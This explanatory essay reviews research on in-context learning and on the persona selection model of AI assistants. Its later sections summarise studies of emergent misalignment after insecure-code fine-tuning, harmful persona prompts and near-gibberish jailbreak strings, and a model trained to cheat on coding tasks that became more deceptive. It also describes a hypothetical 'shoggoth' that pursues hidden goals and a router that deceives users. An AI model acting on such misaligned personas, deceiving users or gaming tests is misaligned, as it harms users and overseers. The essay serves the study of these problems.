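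Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% by both scores, and in the others the two top groups overlapped by 5% to 15%. The scores were still related, since most function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

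This overlap had confounded earlier experiments. A researcher who disables the best induction heads also disables some heads that carry function vectors, and may credit the effect to induction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore disabled heads of one kind while sparing the top 2% of the other, replacing each disabled head's output with its average. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt, and also measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

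| Heads disabled | Effect on accuracy with ten examples | Effect on the gain from the 50th to the 500th token |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads only | Similar to disabling random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | The larger effect in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads only | A large drop, and larger in bigger models | The smaller effect, though the gap narrows in bigger models |

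Much of the disagreement came from using one name for two abilities. Induction heads matter for the gain Olsson and colleagues measured, while function-vector heads matter for learning a task from a few examples. Model size also contributed to the disagreement, since the two kinds of head were about equally important for accuracy in the 70-million-parameter model. Induction heads are therefore not the main explanation of how larger models learn from a few examples. They may still help during training, because many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction.

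Function vectors explain only part of the process, because the evidence shows which heads carry information about the task but not how earlier layers extract it from the examples or how later layers apply it to a new input. The vectors fit the Bayesian account well, since the model seems to encode an inferred task. But a vector that encoded only the single best guess would also pass the test, and the Bayesian formula requires a probability for every task.

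### Testing the Bayesian account by behaviour

One test of the Bayesian account needs only a model's outputs. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias, and a Bayesian reasoner starts by treating every bias as equally likely. After one head, its probability for another head is 2/3. If the second toss is a head, the probability will rise to 3/4, and if it is a tail, the probability will fall to 1/2. Weighted by how likely the reasoner thinks each result is, the average is

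2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

For any prior about the coin, a Bayesian reasoner's current prediction equals the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by the probability it gives each outcome. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. A system that gives heads a probability of about 0.67, and would move to 0.9 after a head or 0.5 after a tail, lacks this property because its next predictions average about 0.77. No prior could therefore make it a Bayesian reasoner about such tosses.

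*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applied this test to language models. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports that the models violated the property, which suggests their in-context learning is not Bayesian.

But the property is required only if the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In most text, order matters a great deal. A language model might average over hypotheses as the formula says and still fail the test because some of its hypotheses allow the coin to change. The failure therefore refutes the claim that these models are Bayesian reasoners about exchangeable data, but not the version by Xie and colleagues, in which the order of examples can matter. The failure doesn't refute their version partly because it assumes less about the data, which also makes it harder to test.

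A second challenge came from small transformers trained on artificial tasks, where researchers know the true prior. Suppose every training prompt comes from one of two regression tasks, y = wx with w = 3 or w = −1, plus noise of variance 1. Given the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a reasoner who knows this should settle on w = 3, which fits them better, and predict 9 for an input of 3. A reasoner who thinks w could be any number, with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, estimates w as 10/6 and predicts 5.

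The first answer works better during training, because only two tasks ever occur. If training includes enough different tasks, however, transformers come to behave like the second reasoner, even though the first strategy would still give a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues discovered this and called it non-Bayesian in-context learning. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) describes a related effect. With an intermediate number of training tasks, a transformer generalises to new tasks early in training but later goes back to the tasks it was trained on.

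Besides the mixture of tasks, the way a network is trained can also matter. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions, with one function per training prompt. In tests, putting linear examples before the quadratic ones made predictions for the quadratic function worse. A Bayesian reasoner who had only encountered one function per prompt would make the same mistake, so the interference alone is not evidence against a Bayesian account.

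The effect of training order is harder to explain with the simple account. Networks trained first on linear functions and then on quadratic ones recovered fastest, and networks trained on a random mixture were the least robust. Both groups were trained on equal proportions of the two kinds of function, so a prior that only matched the training data would have been the same for both.

### Predicting which strategy a network learns

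Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, changed the Bayesian account to cover training as well. They call the two strategies above the memorising predictor M, whose prior includes only the tasks in the training data, and the generalising predictor G, whose prior covers the whole distribution from which those tasks came. Both are Bayesian, but with different priors. According to their account, a network's output is a weighted average of the two:

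prediction = s · M + (1 − s) · G, where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

The weight s depends on how long the network has trained and how many tasks the data include:

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK^β

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much lower M's loss on the training data is than G's, and ΔK^β represents how much more complex M is. The constants α, β and γ are the only free parameters. M must store every training task, so its complexity increases with the number of tasks. The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data and taking the smallest resulting size.

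Early in training, the complexity term dominates, η is negative, and the network generalises. Later, the loss term may overtake the complexity term. If, for example, α = 0.5, γΔL = 0.1 and the complexity term is 10, the two terms are equal when 0.1 × √N = 10, which is after 10,000 steps. If the complexity term is 20, the switch comes after 40,000 steps. With enough tasks, the switch could come later than anyone would train the network, which would explain why networks trained on many tasks appear to generalise permanently.

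Wurgaft and colleagues tested the account on regression, a classification task, and sequences of balls drawn from urns. For each task, they fitted the three constants to some of the trained networks' outputs, then predicted outputs for other combinations of training time and number of tasks. The predictions accounted for 97% of the variance on average for regression, matched the networks' classifications 92% of the time, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the networks' outputs for the urns.

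The account also led to new predictions. One was that networks would drift back towards memorising even when the number of tasks was large, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues had claimed. Wurgaft and colleagues observed a slow drift of this kind. Another was that the time before the switch would grow faster than the number of tasks. It did, although the last two switches they observed did not fit the predicted curve.

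The researchers never used the networks' weights, but they needed the outputs to set the constants. They tested only prompts drawn from the training tasks, in settings where two predictors were enough. The weakest assumption, as they acknowledge, is that the length of a computer program measures how hard a strategy is for a transformer to learn. For example, wider networks memorised more, and the researchers fitted this by giving them a smaller β. Someone who knew how networks of different widths store tasks might be able to explain the smaller β instead of fitting it.

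They think the right question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. This invites Love's objection that theorists can always adjust a rational model's assumptions until the model fits. The defence is that one set of constants had to fit many networks at once, including combinations they had not used to set the constants.

### Inferring the prior from outputs alone

Close agreement with a Bayesian predictor may not show which prior a network has learned, since different priors can lead to the same prediction. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two regression weights. After the same observation, one prior gives a posterior distribution with one broad peak and another gives one with two separate peaks. Both distributions have a mean of (0.5, 0.5), so a researcher who compares only average predictions can't distinguish them.

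They propose sampling from the network instead. They give it a prompt, let it generate many long continuations, and calculate the task that each continuation implies. In one experiment, a small transformer was trained on flips of biased coins, with every bias equally likely. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the distribution of the proportion of ones across its continuations matched the correct posterior almost exactly. With an empty prompt, the distribution matched the prior. They also used the method on urns, regression and sequences in which each item depends on the one before, and again found the shift from memorising to generalising and the later return to memorising.

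This lets researchers test a claim about a network's prior without finding any circuit. The method does not show that the network stores the prior anywhere, because the prior could exist only in the pattern of the network's outputs. It also requires the network to treat its data as exchangeable, or nearly so, and the failed martingale tests suggest that large language models often don't do this.

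### Bayesian inference layer by layer

Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, used the Bayesian account to derive a mechanism. They asked why a transformer should need several layers to infer a task. In a one-layer network, the choice of what information to collect from the examples has to be fixed in advance, but in a deeper network, what one layer collects can depend on what an earlier layer collected.

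Whether it helps to use earlier results to choose later measurements depends on the prior. Suppose the task corresponds to a path down a tree, with a choice between two branches at each of three levels. The tree has seven branching points, but each path passes through only three. A three-layer network can measure the first point, use the result to choose the next one, and reach the end in three measurements. A one-layer network limited to three measurements has to choose all three points beforehand, and will usually choose some that are not on the path.

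With a normal prior, as in the regression examples above, the result of one measurement never changes which measurement is most useful next. Extra layers therefore give no advantage if the total number of measurements stays the same.

In this theory, attention collects information from the examples, and the function vector records everything collected so far. The units between attention layers use this record to select what to collect next. Raj and Reddy trained transformers with linear attention and found that the networks' performance matched the theory. Altering the keys in intermediate layers confirmed that the function vector controls what later layers collect. The networks were small and had a specially designed architecture, so it remains a conjecture that function vectors in language models work the same way.

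### What changed the Bayesian account

The 2021 account had a single prior, fixed by the training documents. The 2025 account adds a second level, at which training gives weight to whole strategies, with more going to the simpler ones at first. This change came from experiments that varied the training data or the length of training and compared the networks' outputs with those of ideal reasoners, not from research on attention heads. Both formulas would be the same if Yin and Steinhardt had instead found that induction heads were responsible for learning from a few examples.

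The new account relies on general facts about how networks learn, namely that they favour simple solutions and that further training brings diminishing improvements. These facts don't specify a location in the network.

The candidate mechanisms were useful in other ways. The gradient-descent construction proved that a network could fit a model to new data without changing its weights. It also correctly predicted how a trained layer would fail on large inputs, which the Bayesian formula alone does not imply. The dispute over induction heads led researchers to separate two abilities they had been calling in-context learning. This clarified what the Bayesian account has to explain, though it didn't change the account itself. A behavioural comparison might have revealed the same distinction, but the effects of disabling different heads made it much harder to miss.

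A mechanism could still limit where the functional account applies. If Raj and Reddy are right, a network with too few layers can't carry out the inference that a tree-like prior requires, however long it trains. Its predictions should then differ from the ideal ones by an amount we can calculate from its depth. Someone who knew only the formula and the training data would have no reason to expect this difference.

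## Persona selection and prediction in new situations

The persona selection model also treats training as a form of Bayesian inference, but its hypotheses are characters instead of tasks. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) named it in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they don't claim the idea is original. They want to predict what AI assistants will do in untested situations, where a functional account is hardest to trust.

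### Characters as hypotheses

Developers train an AI assistant in two stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. The result is a base model, which has to keep track of what characters want and believe to continue a story well. Marks and colleagues call the characters it can simulate "personas". In post-training, developers train the model further on dialogues between a user and a helpful AI. Marks and colleagues call the AI character whose lines the model writes "the Assistant", to distinguish it from the software.

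The persona selection account consists of four claims. First, pre-training gives the model a distribution over personas. Second, post-training updates this distribution, because each response in the training data raises the probability of characters who would have given it and lowers the probability of those who would not. Third, the result is still a distribution, so a prompt can shift it again. Fourth, the Assistant's traits largely determine how the AI behaves, so we can predict its behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do. These claims imply that something inside the model represents characters, though none of them refers to layers or attention heads.

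Marks and colleagues say they are not claiming that the Assistant explains all of an AI's behaviour, that it is a single consistent persona, that the model always stays in character or that it plays the character accurately. They also accept that the model can learn new skills in post-training, such as the syntax for calling software tools. Each disclaimer is reasonable, but together they leave fewer observations that could count against the account.

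The account easily explains some odd behaviour. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *The persona selection model*, describes Claude telling employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Most characters in the pre-training text are human, so a model that draws on them will sometimes write as if the Assistant had a body.

### Why insecure code leads to broader misbehaviour

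The best-known evidence for the account is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code with a security flaw. Afterwards the models sometimes expressed a wish to harm people, even in conversations unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this did not happen when the code was secure, or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational.

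To explain this, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would put a security flaw in a program without being asked. The character might be careless, sarcastic or malicious. Suppose, for illustration, that the model has three candidate characters, and that a careful programmer would write such code with probability 0.02, a careless one with probability 0.3 and a malicious one with probability 0.6.

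| Training examples | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| One unrequested flaw | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Two unrequested flaws | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Five unrequested flaws | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Any number of requested flaws | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The last row shows the probabilities if the user had explicitly asked for insecure code and all three characters were equally likely to provide it. The example then gives no information about character, so the probabilities stay the same. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why models do not become broadly misaligned under inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training prompt to request the bad behaviour.

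The result depends on the probabilities. If careless programmers wrote such code with a probability of 0.6 and malicious ones with a probability of 0.3, perhaps because malicious programmers hide their work better, the model would adopt the careless character and write bad code but remain well-meaning. As with surprisal theory, the account has content only if something other than the outcome determines the probabilities.

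Soon after the post appeared, one critic objected that most people who write insecure code mean no harm, so if the models had stayed benign, supporters could have said that the account predicted that too. A co-author of the post replied that much of the training code looks deliberately bad. By their estimate, about a sixth of the examples give every user of the computer full access to a file for no apparent reason. They also said that if emergent misalignment had not occurred, they would not have regarded that as strong evidence against the account.

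This reply is consistent, because an observation can strongly support an account even if its absence would have counted only weakly against it. Suppose emergent misalignment had a probability of 0.3 if the account is true and 0.03 if it is false. Observing it multiplies the odds in favour of the account by 10, while failing to observe it would have multiplied them by 0.7 / 0.97, or about 0.72. The reply is still open to question because nobody recorded the 0.3 estimate before emergent misalignment was observed.

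In a related experiment, models fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if they were living in the 19th century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states. The training data clearly favour one kind of author, and even the critic found it hard to see how the opposite result could have supported the account.

The calculation also shows that the Bayesian description cannot be literally true. If it were, the malicious character would be almost certain after thousands of examples, yet the same author accepts that these models rarely give broadly malicious answers. Either fine-tuning provides much less evidence than thousands of independent examples would, or the model has learned a character whose malice is mostly limited to code. The account is consistent with both explanations but does not predict how often the model will misbehave.

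### What inoculated models still learn

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on insecure code with a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation) that described the assistant as malicious and evil. Without that prompt, the trained models seemed well aligned. But the system prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back, and "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also did so to some degree.

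The last result is hard to explain with the persona selection model, since an instruction to write secure code should suggest a careful programmer. A simpler explanation is that the models learned to associate any instruction about writing code with the behaviour they were trained on.

A different paper with the same title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), explains the method without referring to characters. If a prompt already elicits a trait, training has less to change. In one test, the researchers trained a model to give playful, brief responses while the prompt asked for brevity. The model later kept nearly all the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. In another case, the prompt elicited more of a trait than the training required, and training reduced it.

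A Bayesian reasoner about characters might draw the same conclusion, because someone who is asked to be brief and still writes at length is probably not brief by nature. These results therefore don't show which explanation is right. An advantage of the explanation without characters is that researchers can measure, before training, how strongly a prompt elicits a trait and use this to predict the effect.

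### The "toxic persona" feature

Marks and colleagues cite several candidate mechanisms without committing to one. The first comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), which examined the internals of GPT-4o before and after it became misaligned.

They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, including health and car maintenance. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions and selected the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most after fine-tuning. To test whether these features caused misbehaviour, they added each one's direction to GPT-4o's activations, and they kept the ten with the strongest effect.

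One of these, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that get a model to adopt a forbidden persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones.

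The feature was useful for prediction. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, its activation rose substantially, even though the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main test but was more deceptive on others. Someone with only the functional account and the main test scores would have missed both warning signs.

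Wang and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that fine-tuning merely removes the effects of safety training. They repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned. Fine-tuning the misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Both results fit a shift between existing characters better than they fit a loss of safety training.

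But the toxic persona feature is only part of the mechanism. Adding it led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effect of any single feature. Wang and colleagues say that understanding how the features interact may require studying circuits.

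In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Adding a single feature caused misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and features could also return misaligned models to near their original rates of misaligned answers. They then asked whether ordinary human writing could produce emergent misalignment, since the personas supposedly come from such writing. They concluded that relevant content was not enough, and that the structure of the responses or the phrasing typical of language models was also important. A version of the persona selection model that considers only the content of what a character says would not predict this.

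### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. Runjin Chen and others extracted such vectors in 2025 for traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding a vector to the model's activations produced the trait, and prompts and fine-tuning could also shift the activations along the vector. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors extracted early in pre-training still steer the model after post-training. This supports the claim that post-training uses characters the model has already learned.

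Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant persona in the activations of three models. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, such as a jester, a lawyer or a ghost. Each role had five versions of its instructions and 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. After discarding responses that didn't fit the role, the researchers averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions in which these averages differed most.

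In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the models' default behaviour lay close to the consultant end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation during default behaviour minus the average for the roles, and this axis roughly aligns with the main direction.

The researchers asked the models to play roles and then measured how the roles differed, so it is unsurprising that they found some such axis. The effects of moving along it are better evidence. When the researchers pushed the models away from the Assistant, the models more often gave themselves human names and backgrounds, or spoke like mystics. Pushing two base models toward the Assistant made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants, although they had no training as assistants.

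The axis also helped control harmful behaviour. Prompts that assigned a harmful persona succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, compared with a rate of harmful answers of 0.5% to 4.5% without those prompts. Lu and colleagues reduced the rate by limiting how far the model could move from the Assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the minimum allowed position. When v has length 1 and τ is 5, the formula adds 3v to h if the position is 2, and leaves h unchanged if the position is already above 5. Applying the formula to several layers of two models cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability.

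The limit also applies to drift in long conversations. Models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code, but moved away when simulated users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The functional account allows for this, since prompts can change the distribution over characters, but it doesn't predict which conversations will cause drift. Lu and colleagues could measure the drift as it happened.

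A model's position on the axis is not enough to identify the character it is playing, however. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but models gave more harmful answers when playing the demon. Across many roles, a model's position on the axis in its first response had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in its next response, accounting for 15% to 27% of the variance.

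### Are reused representations easier to find?

Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may favour their account too much. Features that a model keeps from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features it develops in post-training. Researchers would then find mostly reused features even if new ones mattered just as much.

The GPT-4o study illustrates this worry. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pre-training data because they expected the important representations to form during pre-training. This would make it hard to find a feature that is active only in a post-trained model's dialogues. Other researchers have compared base and post-trained models and found features specific to the post-trained ones, including features for refusals and for questions about the model's emotions. In one study, these made up less than 1% of the features, but a small number can still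 be important.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) claims direct support for the persona selection model because probes detected emotion just as well in base models as in post-trained ones. This result shows that the information was there before post-training, but not that post-training selects a character who has those emotions, since a model could also learn new ways to use information it already had.

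### Three ways to organise the same assistant

Even if the Assistant comes from pre-training, something else in the model might also have goals. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities, including the three below. The shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, is a popular image for an alien agent behind a friendly mask.

| View | Where goals come from | What could happen in an unusual situation |
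|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters, which the model simulates | The Assistant still acts according to its traits |
| Router | The characters, and a simple mechanism that chooses between them | The mechanism makes a bad choice, but the output still resembles some character |
| Shoggoth | The model itself, which plays the Assistant for its own purposes | The model stops playing the Assistant and pursues its own goals |

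All three views are compatible with the assistant being polite and helpful in ordinary use. The shoggoth view resembles the concern Hubinger and colleagues raised about learned optimisers. If the shoggoth view is right, knowing everything about the Assistant's character would not be enough to predict the system's behaviour.

Marks and colleagues give an example of how a router could deceive users without any deceptive character. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who doesn't know.

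The two versions give the same answer about the Olympics, but a probe that detects lying might respond only to Alice. A behavioural test could also distinguish them. If a user asked about the Olympics and an event from 2022 in the same question, a lying Alice could still answer the second part, but Bob could not. This test is easy to devise because the example specifies the two characters, but nobody has a list of a real model's characters or of what each one knows.

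### The coin flip

Marks and colleagues report an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message instead of replying as the Assistant, its usual role. The message said that a coin flip would decide between two tasks. If the coin came up heads, the task was to calculate a probability with dice, and if it came up tails, the task was to write a program to help poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result of the flip.

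It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers repeated the test with five tasks the model tends to prefer and five it tends to avoid, using every combination and reversing heads and tails, for 50 prompts in total. The post-trained model consistently favoured the result that led to the preferred task. The base model typically gave each result a probability of around 50%.

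This is evidence against the strictest version of the operating-system view, in which a post-trained model only predicts text, because a fair coin's odds do not depend on the task. But the other views can explain it. A shoggoth might share the Assistant's preferences. On a looser operating-system view, the Assistant's traits might affect everything the model writes. The model might also have learned to tell stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like.

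Other observations are also mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file, much as a base model might. This counts against the idea that the model is a shoggoth that always pursues its own goals. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the beginning of a document on how to produce anthrax, it always changed the subject, even though the text contained no Assistant.

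Marks and colleagues conclude that these observations give little evidence for one view over another. To learn more, supporters of each view would have to predict where the Assistant's preferences should appear. If its traits leak into all text, for example, they should affect stories with no AI in them.

### Trying to play the character and failing

Some model mistakes don't resemble anything a human character would say. Models have ranked 9.11 above 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the correct conclusion in its reasoning, answered no, then apologised and changed its answer to yes. Researchers have also found near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests.

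Marks and colleagues compare such cases to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the real boiling point. Either way, the line is an attempt to portray the character. It would not be if the author wrote it for another purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. Marks and colleagues think the models' mistakes are of the first two kinds, so the model is still portraying the Assistant, but badly.

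This explanation is risky because it can account for any failure. Behaviour that resembles a human character's counts as support for the account, but so can behaviour that doesn't, if it is explained as a failed imitation. The account can also accommodate one reader's alternative suggestion, that the near-gibberish strings might lead the model to treat the Assistant as having changed its mind.

Supporters of this explanation could make it testable without specifying a mechanism. If a model miscounts letters because it lacks the ability, it should miscount them in every role and in text that contains no dialogue. If it counts correctly as a schoolteacher but not as the Assistant, lack of ability is the wrong explanation. The model can clearly add 3 and 5, so Marks and colleagues suggest that its contradictory answers about 3 + 5 = 8 come from a conflict between believing that the Assistant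 is knowledgeable and believing that it answers "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. If so, asking "What is 3 + 5?" should remove the contradiction.

### Would a committed mechanism be easier to refute?

A mechanism could provide a separate test of whether the model was still playing the Assistant. When a near-gibberish string makes a model comply with a harmful request, a researcher could check the model's position on the Assistant Axis. If the model had moved far from the Assistant, a change of character would be the better explanation. If not, the model might be playing the Assistant badly, or it might have changed character in a way the axis doesn't capture, since the axis would not distinguish an angel from a demon, for example.

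Supporters of the persona selection model could claim that training on insecure code causes broad misbehaviour only by activating the toxic persona feature. A single model that misbehaved broadly after this training while the feature was inactive would refute that claim. It would be only weak evidence against the persona selection model itself, because another of the ten features that Wang and colleagues found could represent the character.

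*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) poses a greater challenge to the persona selection account. It proposes that harmful fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to distinguish characters, rather than just making a bad one more probable. When fine-tuned models answered questionnaires in character, they chose extreme ratings more often and were less consistent when the same character was asked the same question again. In the harmfully fine-tuned version of Qwen3-235B, the representations of different personas also varied along fewer dimensions than in the original model or a version fine-tuned on harmless data.

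The paper presents collapse as one aspect of emergent misalignment, so both accounts could be partly right. If supporters of persona selection called the damage another case of playing characters badly, they would weaken their explanation of emergent misalignment, which relies on the model playing a malicious character well enough to extend its malice from code to other subjects. The problem showed up in the questionnaires without access to the model's internals, and the measurements in Qwen3-235B made it harder to dismiss as a change in how the models use rating scales.

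*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether it will fully explain the model's behaviour. A theory of fine-tuning that specified how far and how quickly the distribution should move could predict the character's coherence without identifying a circuit. Wurgaft and colleagues did something similar for small networks by predicting when a network would switch strategies.

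### Predictions about new kinds of training

The account does suggest an intervention whose effect researchers can predict before testing it. If assistants draw on the AI characters in their pre-training data, adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to that data should make the assistants behave better. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and others (2026), who found that adding descriptions of good or bad AI behaviour shifted the finished assistant's behaviour in the same direction.

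*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) included such data from the start of pre-training. At the end of pre-training, the model scored 52.1% on a test of the desired values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training. This fits the view that pre-training supplies a character and post-training selects it. It also fits a less specific account, in which the model learns facts about how AIs should behave and post-training teaches it to act on them.

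The persona account will face a harder test as developers use more post-training. Marks and colleagues expect that much more of it could give models goals that don't belong to any persona. They did not find the account a worse guide in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they say this is an impression they haven't measured. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay about artificial superintelligence, argues that persona theory is and will remain an incomplete model of how AI behaves. Marks and colleagues also leave open how complete it is. They suggest that training on unfamiliar work, such as operating factories from sensor data, might produce systems that behave less like characters, because no character in the pre-training text does that work.
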